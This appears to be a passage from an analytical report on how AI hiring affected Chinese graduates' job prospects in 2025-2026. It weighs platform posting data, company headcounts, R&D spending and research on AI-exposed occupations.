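Unemployment was much lower among older workers. 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) reports October unemployment of 7.3% for people aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59. The urban rate for all ages averaged 5.2% over the first ten months, the same as in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

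The youth unemployment rate includes people who left school at 16 and misses many people with master's degrees, who are often 25 or older when they finish, so it doesn't measure graduate unemployment. The best account of graduates' prospects from the spring comes from a careers adviser at one of the top five universities in East China, who told Caixin in April that overall hiring and average salaries were both falling and that the hiring season was worse than those of 2024 and 2025. This is one person's view from one university, but students at less prestigious universities probably did no better.

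AI accounted for all of the 3.56% growth in Maimai's count of campus postings. Other campus postings fell, so the overall growth doesn't necessarily contradict the adviser. A university that sends many students into banking, publishing or the civil service could easily have seen a decline while Maimai's technology-heavy market grew slightly.

### Who could reach the AI jobs?

At the top of the market, employers competed for a few people with advanced degrees. Caixin reported that new PhD graduates from leading institutions who could train large models earned more than 1 million yuan a year on average, and that some earned over 3 million (about $440,000). Computer science graduates from elite universities could get up to 600,000 yuan at internet companies.

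Even a graduate with a master's in electronic engineering from Tsinghua University had to go through many interviews to get offers. The graduate, whom the Japanese edition of People's Daily interviewed under the pseudonym Yu Bai, began applying in August 2025. Yu received offers for algorithm jobs from ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, then chose a graduate programme at Meituan that started in July 2026. Interviewers cared most about whether Yu could turn a business problem into one that AI could solve.

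Up to 60% of the AI postings on 51job were open to people without a master's degree, and Tencent's intern drive accepted undergraduates. What a student had studied probably mattered more than the level of their degree. 张 and colleagues found in the Peking University and Zhaopin data that software development and medicine were among the fields where successful applicants were least likely to come from an unrelated subject.

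Humanities students at less competitive universities had the hardest time. Caixin described graduates who sent dozens of applications and did 20 or 30 interviews for a handful of offers, while humanities students often had only one or two options. Many of the new AI tasks also required technical knowledge that these students could not learn quickly.

Students of technical subjects had a problem too, because university courses lagged behind the technology. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but according to Caixin the courses turned to large language models only in 2025. By then, students in the class of 2027, which the intern drives targeted, were about halfway through the four-year degrees they had begun in autumn 2023. Those who had already taught themselves about large models had a clear advantage.

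The delay begins even earlier, when students choose a subject. Researchers who built a database of Chinese job postings compared it with university admissions records to see whether the subjects that became harder to get into were also the ones employers increasingly wanted. The correlation was only about 0.23, so changes in one explain about 5% of the variation in the other. Applicants also respond to the job market in the year they apply, but they don't enter it until four years later.

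People from other fields also found ways to get AI jobs. Caixin describes a Tsinghua law graduate who interned at the start-up Moonshot AI in 2024, joined a large internet company and then transferred to its large-model team. An archaeology student used an internship in cultural content to get a job at an AI start-up, where they learned to build products with coding tools. Others started in operations or product roles, or showed employers a portfolio of their own projects.

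These stories come from people who succeeded, so they show that the routes exist but not how often they work. The law graduate thought people from the humanities could get into top teams if they had switched in 2023 or 2024, which implies that it has since become harder. Non-technical roles made up only about 17% of Maimai's AI postings in 2025, and many employers wanted experienced people for them.

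At a start-up, graduates could try several roles, but they risked ending up with routine tasks and little supervision. Large companies offered more stability and formal training, but narrower work. Some graduates believed that six months at DeepSeek would raise their market value more than a longer period at an internet giant. Most did not really have this choice, because Moonshot and similar start-ups hired so few people that getting in took luck as well as good grades and skills.

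Li Chang'an, a researcher at the University of International Business and Economics, suggested to People's Daily that new graduates combine their subject with AI tools. This is sensible advice for an accountant or a biologist, who knows things a programmer doesn't, but it helps less if employers in the person's field are cutting back.

### Were there enough candidates?

In December 2025, Maimai reported that candidates for AI jobs outnumbered the jobs for the first time. In March 2026, it reported 0.97 candidates per posting, so the apparent surplus had become an apparent shortage.

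The change in the ratio of candidates to AI jobs was probably small. A fall from 1.02 to 0.97, for example, is a drop of five candidates per 100 jobs. Maimai's December ratio was above 1, and if it was only slightly above, a similar drop was enough to change the headline from a surplus of candidates to a shortage.

Until then, the longer trend had been towards more competition. Caixin reported from the December data that applications for AI jobs rose by nearly 672% from January to October 2025, while postings rose by nearly 544%. Applications per posting must therefore have increased by about a fifth.

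The dip in early 2026 was most likely seasonal. The December report covered ten months, while the March report covered only January and February. Many Chinese workers wait for their annual bonus before looking for another job. Bonuses are often paid around the Spring Festival, which came late in 2026, so employers may have started advertising before these workers started looking.

Maimai's figures for the whole new economy support this explanation. In January and February, candidates per posting fell by a fifth while postings grew by about 13%, so the number of candidates must have dropped by about 10%. For January to April, there were again about two candidates per posting. AI candidates may have returned in the same way.

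Maimai's changing definition of an AI job could also have helped lower the ratio of candidates to postings. If the platform began to count more advertisements as AI postings but kept the same rule for AI candidates, the ratio would fall without anyone changing jobs.

An average for all AI jobs is of little use to an individual applicant. The table below shows a hypothetical market of 1,000 AI openings with Maimai's overall ratio of openings to candidates. The first row uses Maimai's figure of seven openings per candidate for high-performance computing engineers, and the other numbers are invented.

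| Type of job | Openings | Candidates | Candidates per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 100 | 14 | 0.14 |
| Other engineering | 600 | 360 | 0.6 |
| Product and operations | 300 | 600 | 2.0 |
| All AI jobs | 1,000 | 974 | 0.97 |

Here the overall market looks almost perfectly balanced, yet half of the product and operations candidates cannot get a job in their field. The 86 computing jobs that nobody can fill don't help them, because retraining would take years. Both of Maimai's reports could therefore be accurate about the total but match few people's experience.

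The ratio also doesn't measure whether employers want the candidates they have. 张 and colleagues looked at occupations with high "AI exposure", such as software, data analysis and content creation, where large language models could affect much of the work. After ChatGPT's release, jobs in the more exposed occupations attracted more applicants, but employers replied to a smaller share of those applicants. A job received an average of 11.3 more applications for each standard deviation of exposure, which is roughly the typical difference between occupations.

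### Is AI replacing other work?

Software-engineer postings on Boss Zhipin rose 10.9% in early 2026, even though AI now writes so much code. Caixin took the rise as a sign that AI's effect on Chinese jobs may be more gradual than many people fear. The platform's revenue from AI-related postings more than doubled in the first quarter, so AI hiring and ordinary software hiring grew together.

The figure is reassuring about the number of programming jobs, but it doesn't separate junior from senior ones, so postings for experienced engineers could have risen while those for new graduates fell. A posting also stays in the count until the employer removes it, so the total can rise simply because jobs take longer to fill.

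In the Peking University and Zhaopin study, 张 and colleagues divided education into five levels and classed applicants as overqualified if their level was above the one the job required. They used an encouraging reply from the employer as a substitute for a hire. Among applications that received one, the share from overqualified applicants rose from 52.0% in 2021 to 64.9% in 2025. Of these applications, among those from people with at least a junior college education, the share from people who had studied an unrelated subject rose from 40.7% to 49.3%.

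Employers increasingly chose overqualified people from the applications they received, which may have pushed out applicants whose education matched the job exactly. Applicants' own behaviour did not change much. Throughout the period, 40% to 45% of applications went to jobs below the person's level of education.

After ChatGPT's release, overqualification grew more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers suggest that employers there began to describe tasks more precisely and demand more complex skills, which discouraged unsuitable applicants. The slowdown may also partly reflect higher entry requirements rather than better matching. If a company raises its requirement from a junior college diploma to a bachelor's degree, a graduate with a bachelor's degree no longer counts as overqualified, even though the graduate's skills and the pay are the same, and applicants with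 only the diploma are no longer eligible.

The study can't show that AI destroyed jobs, because it measures the fit between people and jobs rather than the number of jobs. ChatGPT also appeared within weeks of the end of China's strict Covid controls, so some of the changes after late 2022 may have had nothing to do with AI. The data stop in July 2025, before the hiring boom of early 2026.

The researchers behind the job-posting database tried to measure the loss directly. They sorted about 40 million online postings from January to April 2026 into 1,267 occupations and used a language model to score how far current AI could speed up or take over each task. They found that 33.2% of the postings were for work highly exposed to AI, and 26.6% of all postings were for highly exposed work that also relied relatively little on human judgement, relationships or physical presence.

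Exposure measures only what AI could do. To estimate what had already happened, the researchers compared exposed occupations with the least exposed tenth, mostly hands-on jobs, using late 2023 as the starting point. The shortfall in postings was 2.6% in early 2024, 30.1% in early 2025 and 16.9% in early 2026. It totalled about 13.6 million postings over the three periods.

That total may be too high. If demand for drivers or security guards grew for reasons unrelated to AI, the method would make the exposed occupations look worse by comparison. It also counts a copywriting job as lost if the employer advertises it again as "AI content operations". In some groups of occupations, the shortfall in 2025 was larger than the share of the work that AI could do even in theory. The researchers think companies panicked and cut too much, but the method may instead have counted cuts that AI didn't cause.

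The pattern over time is more convincing than the total, because a second platform also had its largest shortfall in 2025 and a smaller one in 2026, even though its overall number of postings moved in the opposite direction. Boss Zhipin's 10.9% growth fits this pattern, since it is measured from early 2025, when the shortfall was at its worst. Some of the new demand for programmers may therefore have been a recovery.

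Junior office workers were hit hardest. Among jobs paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month, one standard deviation more exposure to AI went with a fall of about 27% in an occupation's share of postings. The fall was about 22% for jobs requiring one to three years of experience, but only 5% for those requiring five to ten. Among jobs paying more than 50,000 yuan a month, more exposed occupations gained share. Employers seem to want experienced people who can use AI, and fewer beginners for tasks that AI can now handle.

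Two occupations show why a fall in postings doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Copywriters' share of postings fell by about 84% between late 2023 and early 2026, but the share of copywriting tasks across all jobs fell by only about 16%. Companies still wanted the writing and had apparently given it to people with other titles. Truck drivers' share of postings fell by about 62%, yet demand for their kind of tasks rose, so the researchers attributed the decline to something other than AI.

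For a graduate, the copywriter's case is more worrying. The writing still needs doing, but somebody in marketing or sales may now do it with an AI tool, and a junior writer has lost an entry-level job.

### Will AI create enough jobs to make up for this?

Xinhua reported in November that the Chinese government hopes to use AI to create jobs while dealing with its effects on employment. Maimai's campus data offers some support for this hope, as the increase in AI postings was slightly larger than the fall in all others. Even allowing for jobs that employers retitled, companies were clearly not cutting graduate recruitment across the board.

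The new jobs don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. A history graduate who would once have become an editor can't easily take a job in agent development. Some of the largest increases elsewhere were in work that few graduates want. In the 40-million-posting database, food-delivery riders' share of all postings rose by 1.61 percentage points, while their advertised pay fell by 7.9%.

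The number of specialised AI jobs is also small. The database gives counts for large-model algorithm engineers, AI product managers, robotics algorithm engineers and data annotators. Together, these four had about 21,000 more postings in early 2026 than in late 2023, while the estimated shortfall in exposed occupations for the first four months of 2026 was about 4.5 million. The four occupations leave out many engineers who work on AI under ordinary titles, and the shortfall estimate may be much too high, but it would have to be more than 200 times too high for the added postings to offset the actual shortfall.

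The start-ups' small workforces are some evidence that AI companies will employ few people. According to Caixin, Moonshot had just over 300 employees in April, MiniMax more than 400 and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, more than 1,000. ByteDance was looking for about four times as many interns as the three companies had employees in total. Meng Fansong, quoted by Caixin, argued that AI depends on a small number of highly skilled people and will not create jobs on the scale of the mobile internet. The mobile internet also needed millions of couriers and drivers, and chatbots don't need a comparable workforce.

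A similar argument applies to high technology in general. *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了* (张, 2026) cites economic models in which growth in high-tech industries creates fewer jobs than growth in property or services. Property development, for example, supports long supply chains with many small firms and ordinary workers.

The size of the start-ups is weaker evidence than it looks, because most AI jobs are at larger companies and many involve applying models built elsewhere. A model from a company of 300 people could create or remove thousands of such jobs at banks, factories and hospitals. Most job seekers' prospects depend on how many people those employers hire and cut, and the evidence so far on junior office work is discouraging.

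Caixin reported that some graduates hope to start "one-person companies", using AI for programming, design and marketing. Recruitment platforms' figures would not include this work.

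## Did the postings and internships become jobs?

Companies certainly filled some of the AI jobs they advertised in 2026, but no published figure shows how many. Alibaba had 6.8% more employees in June 2026 than a year earlier and Tencent had 4.2% more, though these totals don't separate AI staff from other staff. Most of the students who interned that summer could not start permanent jobs until 2027. Large technology companies kept recruiting for AI work in the autumn.

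### Why postings can outrun hires

Suppose a company wanted ten agent engineers in early 2025, advertised each job once and filled seven. A year later it again wants ten, but candidates are harder to find, so it advertises each job in both Beijing and Shanghai, making 20 postings. After two months it has filled four jobs, so it advertises the other six again in both cities, adding 12 postings. It then fills three more. Its postings have risen from 10 to 32, but it has hired seven people each year.

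Duplicate postings raise the growth rate only if they make up a larger share of the total over time. That is likely when candidates are scarce, because employers search more widely and for longer. Maimai does not appear to have said whether it removes duplicates.

Employers also had little chance of filling some jobs, including most of those for high-performance computing engineers. Other vacancies go to existing staff, such as the law graduate who transferred to a large-model team, and so add no one to the payroll.

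Postings can also understate hiring. Baidu's autumn campus recruitment offered 74 positions, according to Global Times, but these are almost certainly types of job, and Baidu may hire dozens of people for a single type. At the top of the market, a company may not need to advertise. Lin Fan pointed out in 赵雯琪's article that AI specialists often know each other through papers, open-source projects and former employers. A company that wins over one of them may be able to reach a whole group that ordinary recruitment misses.

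The best evidence of hiring would be payroll or social insurance records that show when people started work and in what job. Companies could also publish how many AI staff they hired and how many left. Without such data, the evidence is limited to total headcounts, spending on staff, and Maimai's record of where its users work.

### Headcounts at Alibaba and Tencent

Stock Analysis' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (HKG:9988)* (2026) lists Alibaba's headcount for each quarter to March 2026, and Alibaba gave the June figure with its quarterly results. Jiemian's *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3* gives Tencent's headcount for September 2025.

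| Company | 30 Jun 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 30 Jun 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 123,711 | 126,661 | 132,165 | +8,454 (6.8%) |
| Tencent | 111,221 | 115,076 | 115,927 | +4,706 (4.2%) |

Alibaba's headcount growth partly matches the timing of the boom. Headcount rose by 3,265 between January and March 2026, more than in any quarter of 2025, and Maimai's twelvefold figure covers two of those three months. But headcount rose by only 703 from April to June, when AI postings on Maimai were still many times their level of a year earlier. Alibaba also employs many people outside technology. Revenue in its quick-commerce business, which includes the grocery chain Freshippo, grew by 45% in the June quarter, so some of the new staff may work in shops.

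Most of Tencent's increase came before the boom. It added 3,855 people between June and September 2025, when many new graduates start work, and only 851 over the next nine months. Even those 851 may have come from an acquisition rather than recruitment. In the first half of 2026, its subsidiary Tencent Music bought a large online audio company for about 14 billion yuan, and that company's employees joined the group. If they numbered more than 851, the rest of Tencent had fewer staff in June 2026 than in September 2025.

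Tencent could still have hired many people, because headcount also depends on how many leave. If 8% of a workforce of 115,000 leave in a year, the company must hire 9,200 people to stay the same size. It could replace departing staff with AI engineers without growing.

Headcount would also grow much more slowly than postings even if companies filled every job. If a company with 1,000 AI specialists used to add 50 a year and now adds 450, its AI recruitment has risen ninefold, but its AI staff grows by 45% that year. If those specialists were one-twentieth of its workforce, total headcount grows by little more than 2%. The growth at Alibaba and Tencent is therefore compatible with either a large rise in AI hiring or hardly any.

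Alibaba's headcount can also give a false impression of job cuts caused by AI. It fell in 2025 mainly because the company sold Sun Art, a supermarket operator. Yahoo! Finance's *Alibaba Headcount Falls After Sun Art Exit In 2025* reported that the workforce shrank by about 34% that year, from 194,320 to 128,197, as the company focused more on AI. The whole fall came in the first three months, and headcount then rose by 3,877 between the end of March and the end of December. Smaller layoffs could still have taken place in those months if more people joined than left.

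ByteDance, the biggest recruiter, is a private company and does not publish quarterly results like these, so no comparable series exists for it.

### Staff or computers?

Tencent spent 32.7 billion yuan on R&D staff in the first half of 2026, 8.5% more than a year earlier. Since total headcount grew by only 4.2%, Tencent probably employed more researchers and engineers, paid them more, or both. Not all of them work on AI, because Tencent also develops games.

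The rest of the R&D budget grew much faster. Total R&D spending rose by 27% to 49.8 billion yuan, and staff accounted for only about a quarter of the increase, so their share of the budget fell from 77% to 66%. Much of the other money presumably went on computing, since Tencent's costs for running its technical infrastructure rose by 81% over the same period.

Tencent's third-quarter results (2026) show a similar pattern. The company's capital expenditure, which includes computers and data centres, reached 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the amount a year earlier. Alibaba's product development expenses rose 50% in the June quarter. The company attributed the rise mainly to technology infrastructure and R&D staff, but did not give separate amounts for the two.

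A large increase in AI spending is therefore weak evidence of a large increase in jobs. Both companies seem to have spent more on technical staff, but at Tencent, at least, spending on machines grew much faster.

### Where Maimai's users moved

Maimai's report for January to July 2026 comes closest to measuring actual moves into AI jobs. It ranks companies by net inflow of AI workers, the number who joined minus the number who left. 财新网 reported that ByteDance came first, followed by Alibaba, Tencent, the drone maker DJI and the social media company Xiaohongshu.

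赵雯琪 also gives Maimai's ranking by new AI postings, in which ByteDance again came first, ahead of Xiaohongshu, Ant Group and Tencent. ByteDance's position in both rankings suggests that its postings led to a good deal of hiring. But Ant Group was third for postings and outside the top five for net inflow, while Alibaba and DJI were in the top five for net inflow but not the top four for postings. Companies therefore probably differed in the share of advertised jobs they filled or the rate at which they lost staff.

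The differences have several possible explanations. Ant Group may have struggled to fill its jobs or lost more staff. Alibaba's many businesses may advertise under their own names, which would lower its ranking for postings. DJI may find it easier to attract people. It was among the employers that attracted the most interest, and in a survey for the same report, 17.40% of respondents most wanted to join a robotics or smart-hardware company, compared with 11.46% for large-model start-ups and 36.93% for big internet and technology companies.

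Baidu is not among the top places in either ranking, even though it classed more than 90% of its internships as AI-related. That may be because of Baidu's size or how broadly it uses the label.

The published ranking gives no numbers, so ByteDance could have gained ten times as many AI workers as Alibaba, or only ten more. The ranking is also based on net inflow, which is hires minus departures. A company that hires 500 AI workers and loses 400 has a net inflow of 100, so it ranks below one that hires 150 and loses 20, for a net inflow of 130.

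Maimai presumably tracks these moves through the career histories users enter in their profiles. Some people update their profiles months late, or only when they want another job. Students and interns are probably scarce in the data. Maimai must also decide which users are AI workers, and a broad definition would raise the count, as it does for postings.

Even with perfect profiles, the ranking could not show whether China had more AI jobs. When an engineer moves from Tencent to ByteDance, ByteDance gains a worker but the total stays the same. The ranking is more useful for judging which companies are winning the competition for experienced staff.

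### What happened to the interns?

ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent do not appear to have published how many of their 2026 interns received permanent offers, so ByteDance's forecast that more than half would convert to permanent jobs remains unconfirmed.

The lack of evidence is partly due to timing. Most of the interns still had a year of study left, so the June 2026 headcounts came too early to include those whose internships became jobs. The September 2027 figures should include many of them, but mixed in with graduates who applied through the autumn round.

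Even a count of offers would not show how many advertised internships the companies filled or how many interns finished.

It would be even harder to tell whether the drives created additional jobs. Suppose ByteDance had already planned to hire 6,000 graduates from the class of 2027. If it converts 3,500 interns and hires the other 2,500 in the autumn, the internships have changed which students it hires and when, but not how many. The drives would have created additional jobs only if ByteDance raised its target because of them or kept good interns beyond it.

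### The autumn round for the class of 2027

The autumn round is a better test of whether demand lasted, because it offered permanent jobs and began months after the spring announcements. Du reported that DeepSeek started recruiting in late June and planned to at least double the size of every department. Baidu and Huawei followed in July, then ByteDance and Alibaba in early August.

Yicai Global (2026) reported that technical and product jobs made up more than 70% of ByteDance's openings. Besides its new role for AI agent developers, the company recruited graduates for the first time as AI full-stack engineers, who build both the part of an application that users see and the systems behind it. Global Times reported that vacancies for algorithm specialists continued to increase. The 20% growth in product jobs is small compared with Maimai's figures, but changes in Maimai's definitions do not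 affect it because it compares one company's graduate recruitment with its own drive a year earlier.

AI's high share of openings at Baidu (above 90%) and Alibaba (about 80%) doesn't show how many jobs were on offer, because Global Times and Du don't give either company's total. Baidu could have kept its share above 90% while offering fewer jobs than the year before.

The 51job survey covered more than these large companies, and nearly 30% of its 6,352 respondents were recruiting AI talent on campus. But like a count of postings, it measured what companies were looking for rather than whom they hired.

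The jobs resembled those in the market for experienced workers. AI application developers accounted for 53.9% of openings, not far from the 61% share of application jobs in Maimai's AI postings. Pay varied widely by role, with a median of 27,329 yuan a month for large-model algorithm engineers and 8,977 for AI data trainers.

In the survey, 68.3% of employers expected demand for graduates to stay stable but the mix of jobs to change, while only 7.3% expected AI to replace basic jobs and reduce graduate hiring. Among graduates, 35.9% said AI had already replaced some traditional jobs. The two groups chose from different sets of answers, so their views may differ less than these numbers suggest. Xiong Bingqi, director of the 21st Century Education Research Institute, warned that AI could replace some of the basic roles that graduates have traditionally taken.

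### Did demand hold up?

Large technology companies kept recruiting after the spring. ByteDance still had more than 11,000 openings for experienced workers in early October. At a technology job fair in Shanghai on 12 September, AI jobs made up more than 70% of the positions, according to a caption in 财新网's report. Neither figure proves that companies filled the jobs.

Growth was weaker in the wider AI industry, where postings in the third quarter were only 5.2% above their level of a year earlier.

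The technology analyst Liu Dingding told Global Times that the autumn drives were a sharp reversal from several years ago, when some of the same companies were cutting costs and slowing recruitment. The companies could slow it again if AI doesn't earn back what they spend on it. Tencent went from 102.4 billion yuan in net cash in September 2025 to 13.7 billion yuan in net debt a year later. Alibaba's spending exceeded the cash from its operations by 44.7 billion yuan in the June quarter. Both companies remained profitable, so neither was under immediate pressure to stop hiring. If they need to save money, though, it will be easier to cancel next year's graduate jobs than to recover the cost of data centres already built.
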